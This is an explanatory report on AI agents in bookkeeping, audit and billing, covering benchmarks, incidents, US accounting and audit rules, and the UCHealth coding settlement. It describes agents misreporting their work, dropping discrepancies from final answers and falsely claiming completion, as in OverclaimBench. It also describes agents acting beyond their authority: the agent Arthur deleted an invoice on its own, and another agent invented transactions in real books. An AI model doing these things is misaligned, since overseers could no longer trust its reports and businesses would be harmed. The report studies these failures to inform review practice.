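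The models usually noticed contradictions without this pressure. All six together recognized that something was wrong in 1,110 of 1,380 attempts, or about 80%. An alert that an account is out by $845 might therefore work better if it also listed the unpaid invoices for that amount and let the agent leave the difference open. Tumpati and colleagues did not test this.

A reviewer who tried to trace the entries would have had trouble as well. In a smaller set of tests with Gemini 3 Flash, 52% of the entries with the right account and amount cited the wrong documents. Stronger instructions about citations reduced this by only 1.4 percentage points, while removing the irrelevant documents reduced it by 26.4 points. The documents were easier to work with than a real bookkeeper's, since they were clean text with no missing pages or bad scans. But most of the models were small or old by current standards,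 so newer ones may do considerably better.

### Newer models at month-end

*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett et al., 2026) tested stronger models on harder work. Mercor, which sells AI training data, built the test with Ramp, which makes finance software. The 160 tasks are set at month-end in ten fictional companies, each with accounting software, spreadsheets and other files. The agent receives a short request with no list of files and has to find and read an average of 7.5 files per task. In 61 of the tasks, the main job is a reconciliation.

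Accounting experts wrote the tasks, including deliberate traps, and listed what a correct answer to each must contain. An AI judge compared each agent's final answer with the task's list, which had 13.7 criteria on average. Claude Fable 5 did best of the nine models, meeting 56.4% of the criteria overall and 59.4% on reconciliations.

Meeting every criterion was much harder. Claude Fable 5 did so in 9.5% of its attempts. Each model tried every task eight times, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 2.6% of tasks on all eight attempts, the highest share of any model. On 93 of the 160 tasks, no model ever produced a fully correct answer.

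Consistency matters in bookkeeping because the work repeats every month. If an agent gets a reconciliation right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it has a 28% chance of getting twelve in a row right. A good first month is therefore weak evidence that the year's books will be correct, as AccountingBench also found.

The tasks have clear answers for a trained accountant. When other experts solved 20 of them from scratch, their answers differed from the official ones on 3 of 276 criteria. But the agents' scores don't measure error rates for ordinary bookkeeping, because models had done well on much of the original pool of 599 tasks, and Benchek and colleagues kept the companies whose tasks were hardest for them.

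The researchers also removed 24 tasks in which the agent should have asked for clarification or refused. These would have been especially useful for studying false completion claims. If the $845 deposit came with no name and matched no invoice, a good bookkeeper would ask about it. The test provides little evidence of whether an agent would.

### Two zeros that agreed

One practice task shows how a true statement about matching balances can support a false conclusion. A law firm sometimes pays costs on a client's behalf and expects the money back. It should record such a payment as an asset, not an expense, because it is owed the money. The agent had to compare the firm's record of these advances with the main ledger and check whether the firm had treated its costs correctly.

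Both records showed a balance of zero. Muse Spark 1.1, a Meta model, reported that they agreed and that its other comparisons passed. It asked for new labels on three transactions worth $2,950 and concluded that the ledger needed no dollar adjustments, pending a review of some records held elsewhere. But the firm had wrongly recorded $23,500 in outside lawyers' fees as an expense instead of an advance. The agent had found the bills but never opened the document explaining how the firm should record them.

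Benchek and colleagues explain that the agent took the zero balance to mean that nothing needed correcting, but the missing fees were in another account. Someone checking only whether the two balances matched would have reached the same conclusion. The agent's caveat would not have helped much, because it concerned two other cases. A reviewer who looks only for inflated income would also miss the mistake, because it understates profit, unlike the $845 entry, which overstates it.

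In other runs, agents found the right information and then failed to use it. Benchek and colleagues had a model classify 74 low-scoring runs by the three best agents. In seven of those runs, the agent worked out a correct intermediate result and later dropped or contradicted it. Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* describes an agent that identifies a discrepancy and then leaves it out of the final journal entry. A manager who read only the result would miss the discrepancy, even though it would be visible in the agent's log. The researchers did not classify what the final messages said about the work, so the seven runs are not a count of false completion claims.

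Most of the 74 failures came from poor reasoning about information the agent already had. In one, Claude Fable 5 released $15,000 that a donor had restricted to a particular purpose, because it treated a report by the charity's own programme director as the donor's written permission. Moving money from "restricted" to "unrestricted" leaves the total unchanged, so checking the total would not reveal that the charity had no permission to spend it.

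This may explain why more elaborate software helped so little. A system Ramp designed for accounting agents raised scores by 1.2 percentage points on average, and the agents that delegated most to subagents did not gain the most. In the experiment by Smyth and colleagues, subagents greatly reduced the number of unread files, but they help less when the agent has read the right file and misunderstood it.

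Raising the spending limit helped some models more than others. Claude Fable 5 met 11.8% of the criteria with a limit of $1 per task. With a limit of $50, it met 55.2% and spent about $32 on average. Muse Spark 1.1 met 47.2% with the $1 limit. Agents that reached the limit had to submit what they had or score zero, so an agent may have submitted a final answer only because its budget had run out. The same could happen at a firm that puts a low limit on each reconciliation, and its manager would need to know that the agent had stopped early.

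### Scores since July

Newer models score higher. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* lists Gemini 4 Argon at 71.5%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 70.7% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 70.4%, with margins of error of nearly five points, so the three are effectively tied. The leaderboard now uses 100 tasks and averages four attempts instead of three, and these changes could explain part of the rise from July's 56.4%, although a gain of this size in a few months would not be surprising.

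These scores still give partial credit. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* notes that the best models fully complete only a small share of tasks on the first attempt. In the $845 example, an agent could meet most of the criteria by reporting the correct bank balance, ledger balance and difference, and still post the wrong entry. Partial scores are useful for comparing models, but a company can rely on the word "reconciled" only if the whole answer is right.

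DualEntry, another accounting-software company, ran a broader test of 19 general-purpose models on 101 workflows, including bank reconciliation, month-end close and questions about accounting concepts. The best model was 77.3% accurate, according to Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting*. DualEntry concluded that companies need controls in their accounting systems to stop errors from spreading. It sells such systems, but the other tests support its conclusion.

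### What has happened in practice

Some failures in automated bookkeeping became public because a company closed. Public Accountant reports that Bench, an American bookkeeping service with nearly 40,000 customers, shut down suddenly in December 2024 after years of trying to automate the work. Forbes alleged that ScaleFactor, which closed several years before Bench, used low-paid bookkeepers in the Philippines and pretended that AI had done their work. If true, people misreported who did the work. Neither case shows an agent reporting unfinished books as finished.

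Aaron Harris of Sage built Arthur, the experimental agent that denied sending an email, to see whether an agent could reason about bookkeeping well enough to manage without accounting software. He gave it a plain spreadsheet for a fictional company. Harris told Accounting Today that when two invoices arrived from the same vendor, for the same amount, on the same day, Arthur treated them as duplicates and deleted one without asking.

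The books can still balance after a vendor's invoice is deleted. If the company has already recorded the invoice, removing it reduces expenses and the amount owed to vendors by the same sum. The bank balance still matches the company's records because the company hasn't paid yet. If the deleted invoice was not a duplicate, the error comes to light when the vendor asks for the money. Harris thought Arthur was right to suspect a duplicate but wrong to act alone, and did not say whether the second invoice was one.

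The email was a separate incident involving a delivery to Harris's home. Harris did not say that Arthur lied about the invoice or reported the books as complete, so the two incidents don't show an agent covering up a bookkeeping error. No real company's accounts were involved. Harris retired Arthur.

Ellen Choi, who runs the accounting consultancy Edgefield Group, described a similar mistake involving real money. Her assistant, TARS, was monitoring sales of the firm's courses when another firm made a series of unusual but legitimate purchases. TARS mistook them for duplicate payments and prepared refunds worth thousands of dollars. The refunds never went out because TARS could only read the records and needed Choi's approval to issue them. Arthur's guess about duplicates took effect at once because it had permission to change the spreadsheet.

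The CAS Cache's *The Books Only Appeared to Be Overstated by $527k* describes a case in which an agent altered a real company's books. The newsletter's author, Luke Templin, went through several months of bank reconciliations with a friend after an agent worked in the company's QuickBooks Online file. The books appeared to be overstated by $527,000, and the transactions recorded for several bank accounts differed widely from the bank's records.

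The biggest problem resembled the $845 example. The agent apparently could not match customers' payments to their invoices, so it created new transactions instead. It put them in a category called "Ask My Accountant", which is still better than "miscellaneous income" because it shows the accountant that they need review. Other transactions were missing. Templin suspected that the agent had deleted them, but found no deletions in the software's log and guessed that it had never entered them.

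An ordinary bank reconciliation would have exposed these errors, because the accounts visibly disagreed with the bank's records. It isn't clear how long the agent worked before anyone compared them. Templin doesn't name the business or the agent, or say whether the agent reported the work as finished, so the case is evidence of bad bookkeeping but not of a false completion claim. Templin is also the only source for the case, and no published records confirm the $527,000.

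The harm Templin describes is the cost of repairing the accounts. For every affected month, someone has to trace each payment to its invoice, remove the transactions the agent invented and enter the ones it missed. Templin writes that the owner cannot afford this. Neither Harris nor Templin mentions restated accounts or a tax penalty.

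## Who must sign for accounts, audits and tax returns

In a small business, the owner may be the only person to question a false "reconciled". At a company listed on a US stock exchange, several people must sign before investors see the annual accounts. Suppose an agent there makes the $845 mistake with a customer's payment of $8.45 million, then marks the bank account "reconciled", leaving income and receivables both $8.45 million too high. Assume the error is material, meaning a reasonable investor would care about it.

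### The preparer and the reviewer

US securities law requires listed companies to compare their recorded assets with the actual ones at reasonable intervals and to act on any difference, but it lets them decide who signs off on the comparison. Usually two people sign. The preparer signs to confirm that they did the comparison and found support for the explanation of each difference. The reviewer, who is normally more senior, signs to confirm that they examined that support. When an agent does the comparison, an employee may sign as preparer for work they only requested, or the reviewer's signature may be the only human one.

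COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) advises companies to treat an AI system's output as a claim that needs evidence. COSO is a private body sponsored by five accounting and finance associations. Most listed companies already use its 2013 framework to judge their controls, the checks meant to prevent or catch errors.

COSO's guidance distinguishes two ways of approving an agent's work. In the first, which it calls "reliance", a manager approves the entries after looking only at the AI system's output. COSO then expects the company to record the prompt, the configuration, the model version, the reason for any sample and how staff resolved exceptions. In the second, the responsible employee redoes some or all of the matches and documents the review. The company can then keep less extensive records of the AI system because it also has a person's work as evidence.

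The choice affects whether anyone finds the $8.45 million. The agent's output shows no difference, so only redoing the match would lead a reviewer to the open invoice. Checking a sample helps only if the sample includes that deposit. A random sample of 20 out of 200 deposits has a one-in-ten chance of including it, while a reviewer who started with the largest deposits would probably find it at once.

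COSO also describes an agent that posts a match automatically only if its confidence exceeds a tested threshold and the match breaks no policy. The agent sends everything else to a person. It will still post a wrong match that meets both conditions, so COSO recommends periodically redoing reconciliations by hand. COSO also recommends that different people configure the agent and review its work.

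Comparing figures over time can also help catch errors. In another COSO example, an AI process at an unnamed company estimated unpaid expenses from past invoices and missed one when a supplier switched from monthly to quarterly bills. The accounting team found the omission when it examined unexpected changes in the month's figures. An extra $8.45 million of miscellaneous income should stand out in the same way, but the check works only if whoever notices it asks for the invoice instead of accepting the agent's explanation.

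### The chief executive and the finance chief

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 302 requires a listed company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify every quarterly and annual report. Each states that they have reviewed the report and that, to their knowledge, it contains no materially untrue statement and presents the company's finances fairly. They also accept responsibility for the company's controls, state their conclusions about how well those controls work, and confirm that they have told the auditor and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses.

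The statements about accuracy depend on what the officer knows. A finance chief who believes the agent's false report that the accounts are reconciled may certify the overstated income honestly. Section 906 likewise makes it a crime to certify a report only if the officer knows that it does not meet the law's requirements. The maximum sentence is 10 years in prison, or 20 if the officer acted wilfully.

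Ignorance is a weaker excuse if the statements about controls are wrong, because an officer can't sensibly evaluate the control over the bank account without finding out how anyone checks the agent's matches. Neither officer has to redo the reconciliation. Many companies ask managers lower down to sign internal certificates first, but the reliability of these certificates depends on how well the work was checked.

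Section 404 requires management to assess each year whether its controls over financial reporting are effective, and the company must keep evidence that reasonably supports the assessment. Management can't call the controls effective if they have a material weakness, a flaw that leaves a reasonable possibility of a material error going unnoticed. If nobody checks the agent's matches on a large account, the company may have to report a material weakness even if every match that year was right. At larger companies, the outside auditor must also give an opinion on the controls.

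### The outside auditor

The audit firm signs an opinion that the accounts present the company's finances fairly in all material respects. The firm promises reasonable assurance, which is a high level of confidence but not a guarantee. An auditor who asked a sample of customers to confirm what they owe would probably catch the $8.45 million error if the sample included this customer. Confirming the cash balance with the bank would not reveal the error, because that balance is correct.

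The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the professional body for US accountants, published advice for auditors on AI in October 2026. According to *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* (Bacudo, 2026), the AICPA recommends that auditors find out early in the audit how far a company relies on AI in its financial reporting. This AI may be outside the accounting department, since other parts of the business also supply figures.

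Audit firms also use AI, so an auditor may have to check one agent's report on another's work. Congress set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to oversee audits of listed companies. Under its supervision standard, *AS 1201*, the partner in charge of the audit keeps primary responsibility even when others help supervise. Reviewers must evaluate whether the team performed and documented the work, whether the work achieved its purpose, and whether the results support the conclusions. An agent that skipped half the contracts fails the first test. The agent that recorded the $8.45 million compared the records but fails the third test, because its evidence does not support its conclusion.

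When another audit firm does part of the work, the standard requires the lead auditor to obtain a written statement of whether that firm followed its instructions, with an explanation of any departures. The lead auditor must also obtain and review documents from the other firm. An agent's completion claim is much like that written statement, so a reviewer should also check documents showing the agent's work.

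The PCAOB's *AS 1215* requires the audit file to show that the work was performed, who did it, who reviewed it and when. An experienced auditor with no connection to the audit must be able to understand from the file what the team did and found. An oral explanation alone is not enough to prove later that the team did the work.

Auditors must also identify the documents they inspected, for instance by listing the cheque numbers in a sample. But if they select every item above a certain value, they need only describe the group, such as "all checks over $10,000" from October's payments journal. This shorthand is reasonable when a person has looked at them all, but an agent that opened only two-thirds of them could write the same description, and the reader would need its log to discover that it had skipped the rest.

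### Evidence in electronic form

Companies often give auditors bank statements and customer orders as electronic files, which an agent may have copied, reformatted or changed first. The PCAOB has amended its evidence standards to address electronic information and auditors' use of software to analyse it. It says the amendments are meant to make auditors who use such software less likely to sign an opinion without enough evidence.

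One new paragraph, .10A, requires the auditor to evaluate the reliability of information that a company received from outside and passed to the auditor electronically. The PCAOB allows the auditor either to test whether anyone has modified the information or to test the company's controls over receiving, storing and processing it. This could expose an altered bank statement, but it would not expose the $8.45 million error, because the statement is genuine and only the agent's explanation of the deposit is wrong.

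The amendments also emphasize using information at an appropriate level of detail (Federal Register, 2024), and this change is more relevant to that error. The company's total income may look plausible even though a list of individual deposits and unpaid invoices would show the same amount twice.

In July 2025 the Center for Audit Quality, which represents audit firms, asked the PCAOB to delay paragraph .10A. In its *Letter to the PCAOB Requesting Deferral of the Effective Date* (2025), the center argued that the paragraph was not clear enough to apply successfully. The PCAOB issued a policy statement that September and then guidance with worked examples. The effective date did not change, according to WICPA's *PCAOB publishes guidance related to audit evidence amendments* (2025), a notice from Wisconsin's accountancy institute.

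Several other rules have changed or will soon. The most recent amendments, from September 2026, are to QC 1000, a standard on how audit firms manage the quality of their own work. Deloitte's *PCAOB Releases Amendments to Quality Control Standard* (2026) reports that they were meant to reduce firms' costs while still protecting investors.

| Change | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Electronic evidence and technology-assisted analysis, including .10A | Financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025 |
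| Audit file complete within 14 days of the report's release, down from 45, for firms that audited more than 100 listed companies in 2024 | Financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2024 |
| The same 14-day limit for all other firms | Financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025 |
| QC 1000, and amended texts of AS 1215 and AS 2101 (audit planning) | 15 December 2026 |
| September 2026 amendments to QC 1000 | 15 December 2026, if the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves them |

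The electronic-evidence rules first apply to audits of 2026 accounts for companies whose financial year is the calendar year. Most of that auditing falls in early 2027, so there is little experience of how the rules work in practice.

### Reviews that existed only on paper

An audit file can contain every required name and date and still be false. In May 2024 the SEC, which regulates US securities markets, issued an order against the audit firm BF Borgers and its owner, Benjamin Borgers. The SEC found that staff had copied work papers from earlier audits, changed the dates and presented them as new. It also found that the papers described planning meetings that never happened and falsely stated that Borgers and a second reviewer had reviewed and approved the work.

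According to the SEC, the firm's failures affected more than 1,500 filings between January 2021 and June 2023. The firm agreed to pay $12 million and Borgers $2 million, and the SEC permanently barred both from practising before it. They settled without admitting or denying the findings. The firm's clients had to find new auditors and could not reuse the firm's old audit reports in new annual filings.

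The SEC's findings concern people copying files, not AI, but the false papers misled people in the same way as a false completion claim. Investors relied on the audit reports, and anyone who opened the files saw a record of finished work. Checking the names and dates would not have exposed the problem, but comparing the papers with the previous year's or redoing one of the tests from the client's own records might have.

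In an illustrative example from the PCAOB, an audit team did too little testing on a company's acquisition of another business, partly because the partner appeared to rely heavily on a senior manager who was new to the team. A partner can rely too heavily on an agent in the same way, especially if the agent's earlier reports have been right.

### Smaller firms and tax returns

Most small private companies have no Sarbanes-Oxley certifications, and many have no audit. An outside accountant may just arrange the company's figures into financial statements, without giving any assurance that the figures are right. The owner and the bank may then rely on the accountant's name more than they should.

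Professional ethics codes still apply to the accountant. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants added provisions on technology to its international code, which took effect in December 2024. Before using a technology's output, an accountant must determine whether it is appropriate for the intended purpose. Relevant factors include whether the accountant understands the technology well enough to explain its output, and whether the technology has proved effective for that kind of task. The AICPA's code is more general and requires members to supervise their work adequately and obtain enough relevant data to support their conclusions, whatever tools they use.

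The AICPA also has enforceable standards for tax work, and the version in force since January 2024 includes a section on relying on tools. Members may use tax software and similar aids, but must use professional judgment in deciding when to rely on them. Members, not the software maker, remain responsible for the return, even if the product is well known.

A professionally prepared US tax return is usually signed by both the taxpayer and the paid preparer. The taxpayer, or an officer if the taxpayer is a company, declares under penalty of perjury that the return is true, correct and complete to the best of their knowledge. Tax regulations define the signing preparer as the individual with primary responsibility for the return's overall accuracy, so an AI agent can't sign.

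A preparer may generally rely in good faith on information from the client without verifying it, but must ask questions if it looks wrong or incomplete. A preparer who receives books marked "reconciled" therefore has no general duty to redo the bank reconciliation, and an unexplained $845 in miscellaneous income might not prompt a question. If the preparer's own AI agent did the bookkeeping, the good-faith defence is weaker, because the mistake did not come from the client.

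Section 6694 of the tax code penalizes tax preparers for understating the tax owed. If the understatement comes from an unreasonable position that the preparer knew or should have known about, the penalty is $1,000 or half the preparer's income from the return, whichever is greater. For wilful or reckless conduct, it is $5,000 or 75% of that income, whichever is greater.

These penalties would not apply to the $845 error, because it makes the client pay too much tax. They could apply to a case like that of the law firm that recorded $23,500 of recoverable costs as an expense, if the error reduced its tax bill. Preparers are therefore under more pressure to look for missing income than for income counted twice. A client who wants protection from double-counting has to find it elsewhere, perhaps in the contract with the accountant.

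### Can an agent be the preparer?

The PCAOB's standards don't directly address whether an agent can count as the person who did the work. But *AS 2101* defines the audit team in terms of partners, accountants, other professional staff and certain specialists, and the supervision standard defines a specialist as a person. The natural reading is that an agent is a tool and a member of the team must take responsibility for the agent's work.

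The audit file must show who performed each piece of work. If an employee typed one sentence and the agent read 300 invoices, naming only the employee is misleading, but leaving the employee out means nobody is responsible. A clear record would name the employee, identify the agent and state which parts the employee checked. The standards permit such a record but do not explicitly describe it.

The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates audit in the UK, published guidance on generative and agentic AI in March 2026. FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) calls it the first such guidance from any audit regulator. In the guidance's examples, auditors record on the audit file that they used an AI tool and how its output affected their work, while the firm keeps the remaining documentation centrally. This division is sensible,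 but a reviewer with only the audit file would not have the full history of what the tool did.

### How much review is enough

The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) leaves the amount of review to professional judgement. Two of its hypothetical examples show how widely that amount can vary. In the first, a tool summarizes a company's board minutes, and the auditor must also read the minutes to confirm that the summary is complete and accurate. In the second, a tool reads contracts and selects the riskier ones for testing, and nobody routinely reviews how it classified each contract.

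The FRC accepts less review in the second example because the firm has tested the tool on many kinds of contract and people still test the contracts it selects. Auditors also check whether the selection fits what they know about the company. But if the tool wrongly rates a contract as low risk, an auditor may never look at it. The FRC accepts some of this risk because an audit gives reasonable assurance, not certainty, and a tool that reads every contract may still choose a better sample than a person would.

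The US supervision standard also ties the amount of review to risk and to each team member's knowledge, skill and ability. Neither regulator sets a minimum share of an agent's work that someone must check. A fixed percentage would probably be a poor rule, because checking 10% of a thousand small card payments may be excessive, and checking 90% of large deposits could still miss the one for $8.45 million.

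Reviewers also need to guard against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. The FRC suggests that a reviewer may form an independent view of some or all of the answer and compare it with the machine's. For the bank account, a reviewer could look up the largest deposits before reading the agent's explanations. The FRC itself discloses unreviewed AI work in the web version of its guidance, warning readers that an AI tool converted it from a PDF and that no person has verified the result.

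### Is an agent's log evidence?

Audit evidence can be electronic, so a log can go in the audit file. Its value depends on what it records and whether the agent could alter it. A log created by separate software can show that the agent opened a contract. The agent's own statement that it read the contract is much weaker evidence. The experiments with planted defects found that even a reliable log can't show that the agent understood what it read.

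AS 1215 also requires the file to include information the auditor has identified that contradicts the final conclusion on a significant issue. Suppose the audit firm's agent notices that the $8.45 million matches an unpaid invoice but leaves this out of its final report, much as some agents did with discrepancies in the accounting benchmark. The contradiction is in the agent's log, but no person has seen it. The standard does not specify whether "the auditor" has identified it. A cautious firm would search the logs for such findings before signing and keep any it found.

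Auditors must keep their files for seven years and may not delete anything from them after the 14-day deadline. A firm that saves only the agent's final message may be unable to show later what the agent did.

### Whether the existing rules are enough

COSO holds that its framework remains a sound foundation and that companies need to adapt their controls to AI. A good argument for this is that the finance chief, the audit partner and the tax preparer already answer for work that other people do, and replacing a junior employee with an agent doesn't remove that responsibility. Separate AI rules might even help someone argue that the ordinary duties no longer apply. Jim Logothetis, the PCAOB's chair, expects AI to make accounting stronger but thinks it can do only part of an auditor's job (Hood, 2026, *PCAOB's Logothetis*).

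The opposing argument is that the rules assume a human preparer even where they don't say so. The PCAOB's supervision standard makes each team member responsible for raising significant concerns about the accounts. A junior accountant who skips half the invoices knows it, may worry about losing their job, and can explain it later. An agent has no licence to lose, and its explanation may be another false report. Supervisors also learn from past work how far to trust a colleague, but a software update can change how an agent behaves overnight.

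The existing rules work well for deciding who answers for the accounts, but they are less helpful to a reviewer who has an hour to check an agent's report. Agents in the OverclaimBench tests usually misreported their incomplete reviews, so a reviewer who trusts an agent as much as a careful colleague is probably checking too little. Without rewriting its standards, the PCAOB could publish examples of adequate review of agents' work, as it did for electronic evidence.

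## UCHealth: an automatic billing rule and the False Claims Act

A hospital sends out too many bills for a senior person to sign each one, the way an audit partner signs the opinion on a company's accounts. Software can assign the billing codes, but the hospital is still responsible for them. In November 2024, the hospital group University of Colorado Health (UCHealth) agreed to pay $23 million to settle allegations that it had automatically billed emergency visits under the most expensive code without justification.

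The software applied a fixed rule to every visit. It was not an AI agent, and the case did not involve a false report by the software about its own work. UCHealth denied the allegations and settled without admitting liability, so they remain unproved. But the False Claims Act, which the government used in this case, applies to false bills however a hospital produces them.

### How the rule worked

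A hospital bills Medicare for an emergency visit under one of five codes, depending on how much of its resources the visit used. The Colorado Sun, citing state data, reported that Medicare paid UCHealth's main hospital $85.89 for a visit at the lowest level and $621.39 for one at the highest, code 99285.

*UCHealth Agrees to Pay $23M to Resolve Allegations of Fraudulent Billing*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Colorado, describes a rule that UCHealth hospitals allegedly used from November 2017 to March 2021. If staff checked a patient's vital signs, such as blood pressure and breathing rate, more times than the number of hours the patient spent in the emergency department, the visit got code 99285, however minor the illness. For example, four checks in three hours were enough. The rule did not apply to patients who stayed less than an hour.

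The rule resembles one item in the *ED Facility Level Coding Guidelines*, which the American College of Emergency Physicians offers hospitals as a possible model. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *Beware of Automated or AI-Generated Billing Coding to Government Healthcare Programs* (2024), the whistleblower's complaint alleged that UCHealth had adopted these guidelines. For each level, the guidelines list things emergency staff might do for a patient, and any one item is enough to justify the level. One item at the top level is "Requires frequent monitoring of multiple vital signs", and UCHealth sometimes called its own rule "frequent monitoring of vital signs".

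The rule left out the word "requires". Suppose a patient with a sprained ankle has one X-ray and four routine checks of vital signs in three hours. Under the guidelines, the X-ray puts the visit at level 3. The ankle did not require the checks, so they don't raise the visit to level 5. Under UCHealth's rule, they do. Software can count checks much more easily than it can judge whether a patient needed them, which may be why the rule took this form.

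Medicare has no national standard for the five levels, so each hospital writes its own guidelines, which must reasonably relate the levels to the resources used. UCHealth could therefore have argued that "more than once an hour" is a fair definition of "frequent". In the Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* with UCHealth, the government contended that the rule did not reasonably reflect the hospitals' resources and that UCHealth knew this, but no court ruled on these claims.

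### The warnings

According to the agreement, UCHealth's coders complained about the rule many times. Patients complained too, and UCHealth responded to them individually but did not change the rule. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, sent UCHealth reports that consistently labelled it a "High Outlier" for its use of the top code.

An outlier report is weak evidence on its own, because a hospital that treats more severe injuries should use the top code more often. The code was also becoming more common elsewhere. The Colorado Sun cites an analysis in which the code's share of emergency visits rose from 17% in 2008 to 27% in 2017. The coders' complaints are stronger evidence because they identified the rule as the cause. A manager who had seen both the reports and the complaints could not easily attribute the figures to sicker patients.

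The patients' complaints were also a clue that the problem was widespread. When a rule produces a wrong code, every other visit that met the same test may be miscoded too, so correcting one bill may not solve the problem the way it would for a clerk's typing mistake.

Timothy Sanders, the whistleblower, worked at UCHealth as a "revenue recovery auditor", dealing with patients who believed they had paid too much. In April 2021 he sued under a provision of the False Claims Act that lets a private individual sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. He alleged that UCHealth reduced a bill if the patient complained but otherwise did nothing to make sure it was correct. Sanders's share was $3.91 million, or 17% of the settlement. A UCHealth spokesman denied the allegations and said the group had settled to avoid "potentially lengthy and costly litigation" (CPR News,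 *UCHealth says it will pay $23 million in fraudulent emergency department billing*, 2024).

Recoding a few dozen visits from the nurses' notes would probably have exposed the problem. But if the allegations are true, UCHealth's coders had already found it, so the group needed a manager willing to switch off the rule.

### What the government has to prove

The False Claims Act covers requests for government money. A provider that bills code 99285 states that the visit met that code's description. If the visit did not, the claim is false, even if the patient's name, the date and the treatment are all correct.

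A person who submits a false claim, or causes someone else to submit one, is liable only if they acted knowingly. Under the Act's definition in the U.S. Code (2010), this means having actual knowledge that the information is false, or acting in deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard of whether it is true. The government does not have to prove a specific intent to defraud.

Suppose a billing manager uses an AI agent to code emergency visits. If the manager reads a note, sees that the agent's code is too high and bills it anyway, the manager has actual knowledge. If the manager hears that the agent may be overcoding and tells staff not to look at its logs, the manager is acting in deliberate ignorance.

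Reckless disregard is harder to define. In a 2023 case against the pharmacy operator SuperValu, the Supreme Court described it as submitting claims while aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that they are false. The Court also held that a defendant's own beliefs matter, so a company can't avoid liability by inventing a reasonable excuse afterwards. According to a legal digest from the National Academies Press, both recklessness and deliberate ignorance depend on the facts of each case.

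Alexi, a legal research service, quotes a 1999 federal appeals court ruling that negligence and innocent mistakes do not create liability under the False Claims Act.

### When trusting "coded" becomes reckless

The Act does not mention AI agents, so a court would have to apply the same test to a manager who sent out bills because an agent had marked the visits "coded".

Suppose the hospital compared the agent's codes with those of experienced coders before using it, and still rechecks a sample every month. A software update then causes the agent to skip the nurses' notes for some visits but still mark those visits "coded". The next recheck exposes the errors, and the hospital corrects the bills. Some of the bills and the agent's reports of finished work were false, but this is an innocent error because the manager had good reason to trust the agent and acted once that reason was gone.

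Suppose the recheck shows that a fifth of the top-level codes have no support, but the manager keeps billing because the vendor has promised a fix next quarter. The manager knows of a serious risk and has no good reason to take it. This is at least reckless disregard, and it is close to what the government alleged about UCHealth.

The case is harder if the hospital never tested the agent and never received a warning. The manager may have honestly believed that the product worked, perhaps because the vendor supplied impressive accuracy figures. But the manager billed the government thousands of times without anyone at the hospital checking whether the codes were right. One unverified bill would probably be an innocent error, but a year of them without any testing could well be reckless. As evidence about agents spreads, it also becomes harder for managers to say they didn't know the risk.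 A manager who has read that agents in OverclaimBench misreported most of their incomplete reviews can't easily make that claim.

The agent's log could also cause difficulty, because it may show that the agent never opened the nurses' notes. If nobody at the hospital read the log, it doesn't prove that the manager knew, but a court might ask why the hospital kept a log and never looked at it.

A fixed rule is easier to investigate than an agent. Anyone who read UCHealth's rule could see what it did, and searching the records for visits with more checks than hours should find the visits it could have affected. An agent may code two similar visits differently, so one wrong code does not show where the others are. Arnold & Porter advises hospitals to audit automated tools periodically, look for unusual trends in their billing data and respond promptly to staff complaints. If a hospital lets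 software release claims that no coder has seen, many of the people who might have complained about errors will not see them.

### What 1,000 wrong bills could cost

Under the False Claims Act, a hospital that knowingly submits false claims owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. The eCFR's *Civil Monetary Penalties Inflation Adjustment* sets that penalty at $14,308 to $28,619, though the maximum is sometimes reported as $28,618. These amounts date from July 2025 and still apply. *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, a memo from the White House budget office (OMB), explains that a government shutdown prevented publication of the inflation figure needed to update them.

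Suppose one faulty rule overbills 1,000 claims by $50 each.

| | At the minimum penalty | At the maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Government's loss | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Tripled damages | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Penalties for 1,000 claims | $14,308,000 | $28,619,000 |
| Damages and penalties together | $14,458,000 | $28,769,000 |

Even at the minimum, the penalties are about 95 times the tripled damages, because they depend on the number of claims rather than the size of the error. A surgeon who overbilled a single operation by $50,000 would also owe $150,000 in damages, but only one penalty of at most $28,619. The Act's penalties are therefore especially heavy for small errors that software repeats, provided someone acted knowingly.

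Settlements are usually far lower than these totals. UCHealth paid $23 million, exactly double the $11.5 million its agreement describes as restitution. By a rough calculation, the minimum penalties alone could have come to about $300 million. At UCHealth's main hospital, the difference between the highest and lowest codes was about $535. If the restitution equals the overbilling, and every visit should have been billed at the lowest code, the rule affected about 21,500 claims. The minimum penalty when UCHealth settled was $13,946 per claim. The prices come from one hospital and may not match those of 2017 to 2021, but many visits probably should have been billed at a middle code, which would make the number of claims higher.

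Both sides had reasons to settle. At trial, the government would have had to prove that the codes were false and that UCHealth knew it, and it might have lost. The US Constitution also prohibits excessive fines, so a defendant could challenge a $14.3 million penalty for $50,000 of overbilling. UCHealth risked penalties many times larger than the settlement.

Hospitals also fear exclusion, which bars them from federal health programmes. The health department's inspector general offers some companies a corporate integrity agreement, under which they accept oversight of their compliance. According to HHS-OIG's *University of Colorado Health d.b.a. UCHealth*, UCHealth refused one, so the inspector general kept the right to exclude it over the alleged conduct. Another company, Oglethorpe, violated its integrity agreement and accepted a ten-year exclusion beginning in July 2026, according to the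 Department of Justice.

### Returning money billed by mistake

A hospital that overbills innocently must still return the money. The current rule for traditional Medicare, eCFR's *Reporting and Returning of Overpayments*, requires a provider to report and return an overpayment within 60 days of identifying it, or by the due date of any corresponding cost report if that is later. A provider has identified an overpayment when it "knowingly" receives or keeps one, and "knowingly" has the same three meanings as in the False Claims Act.

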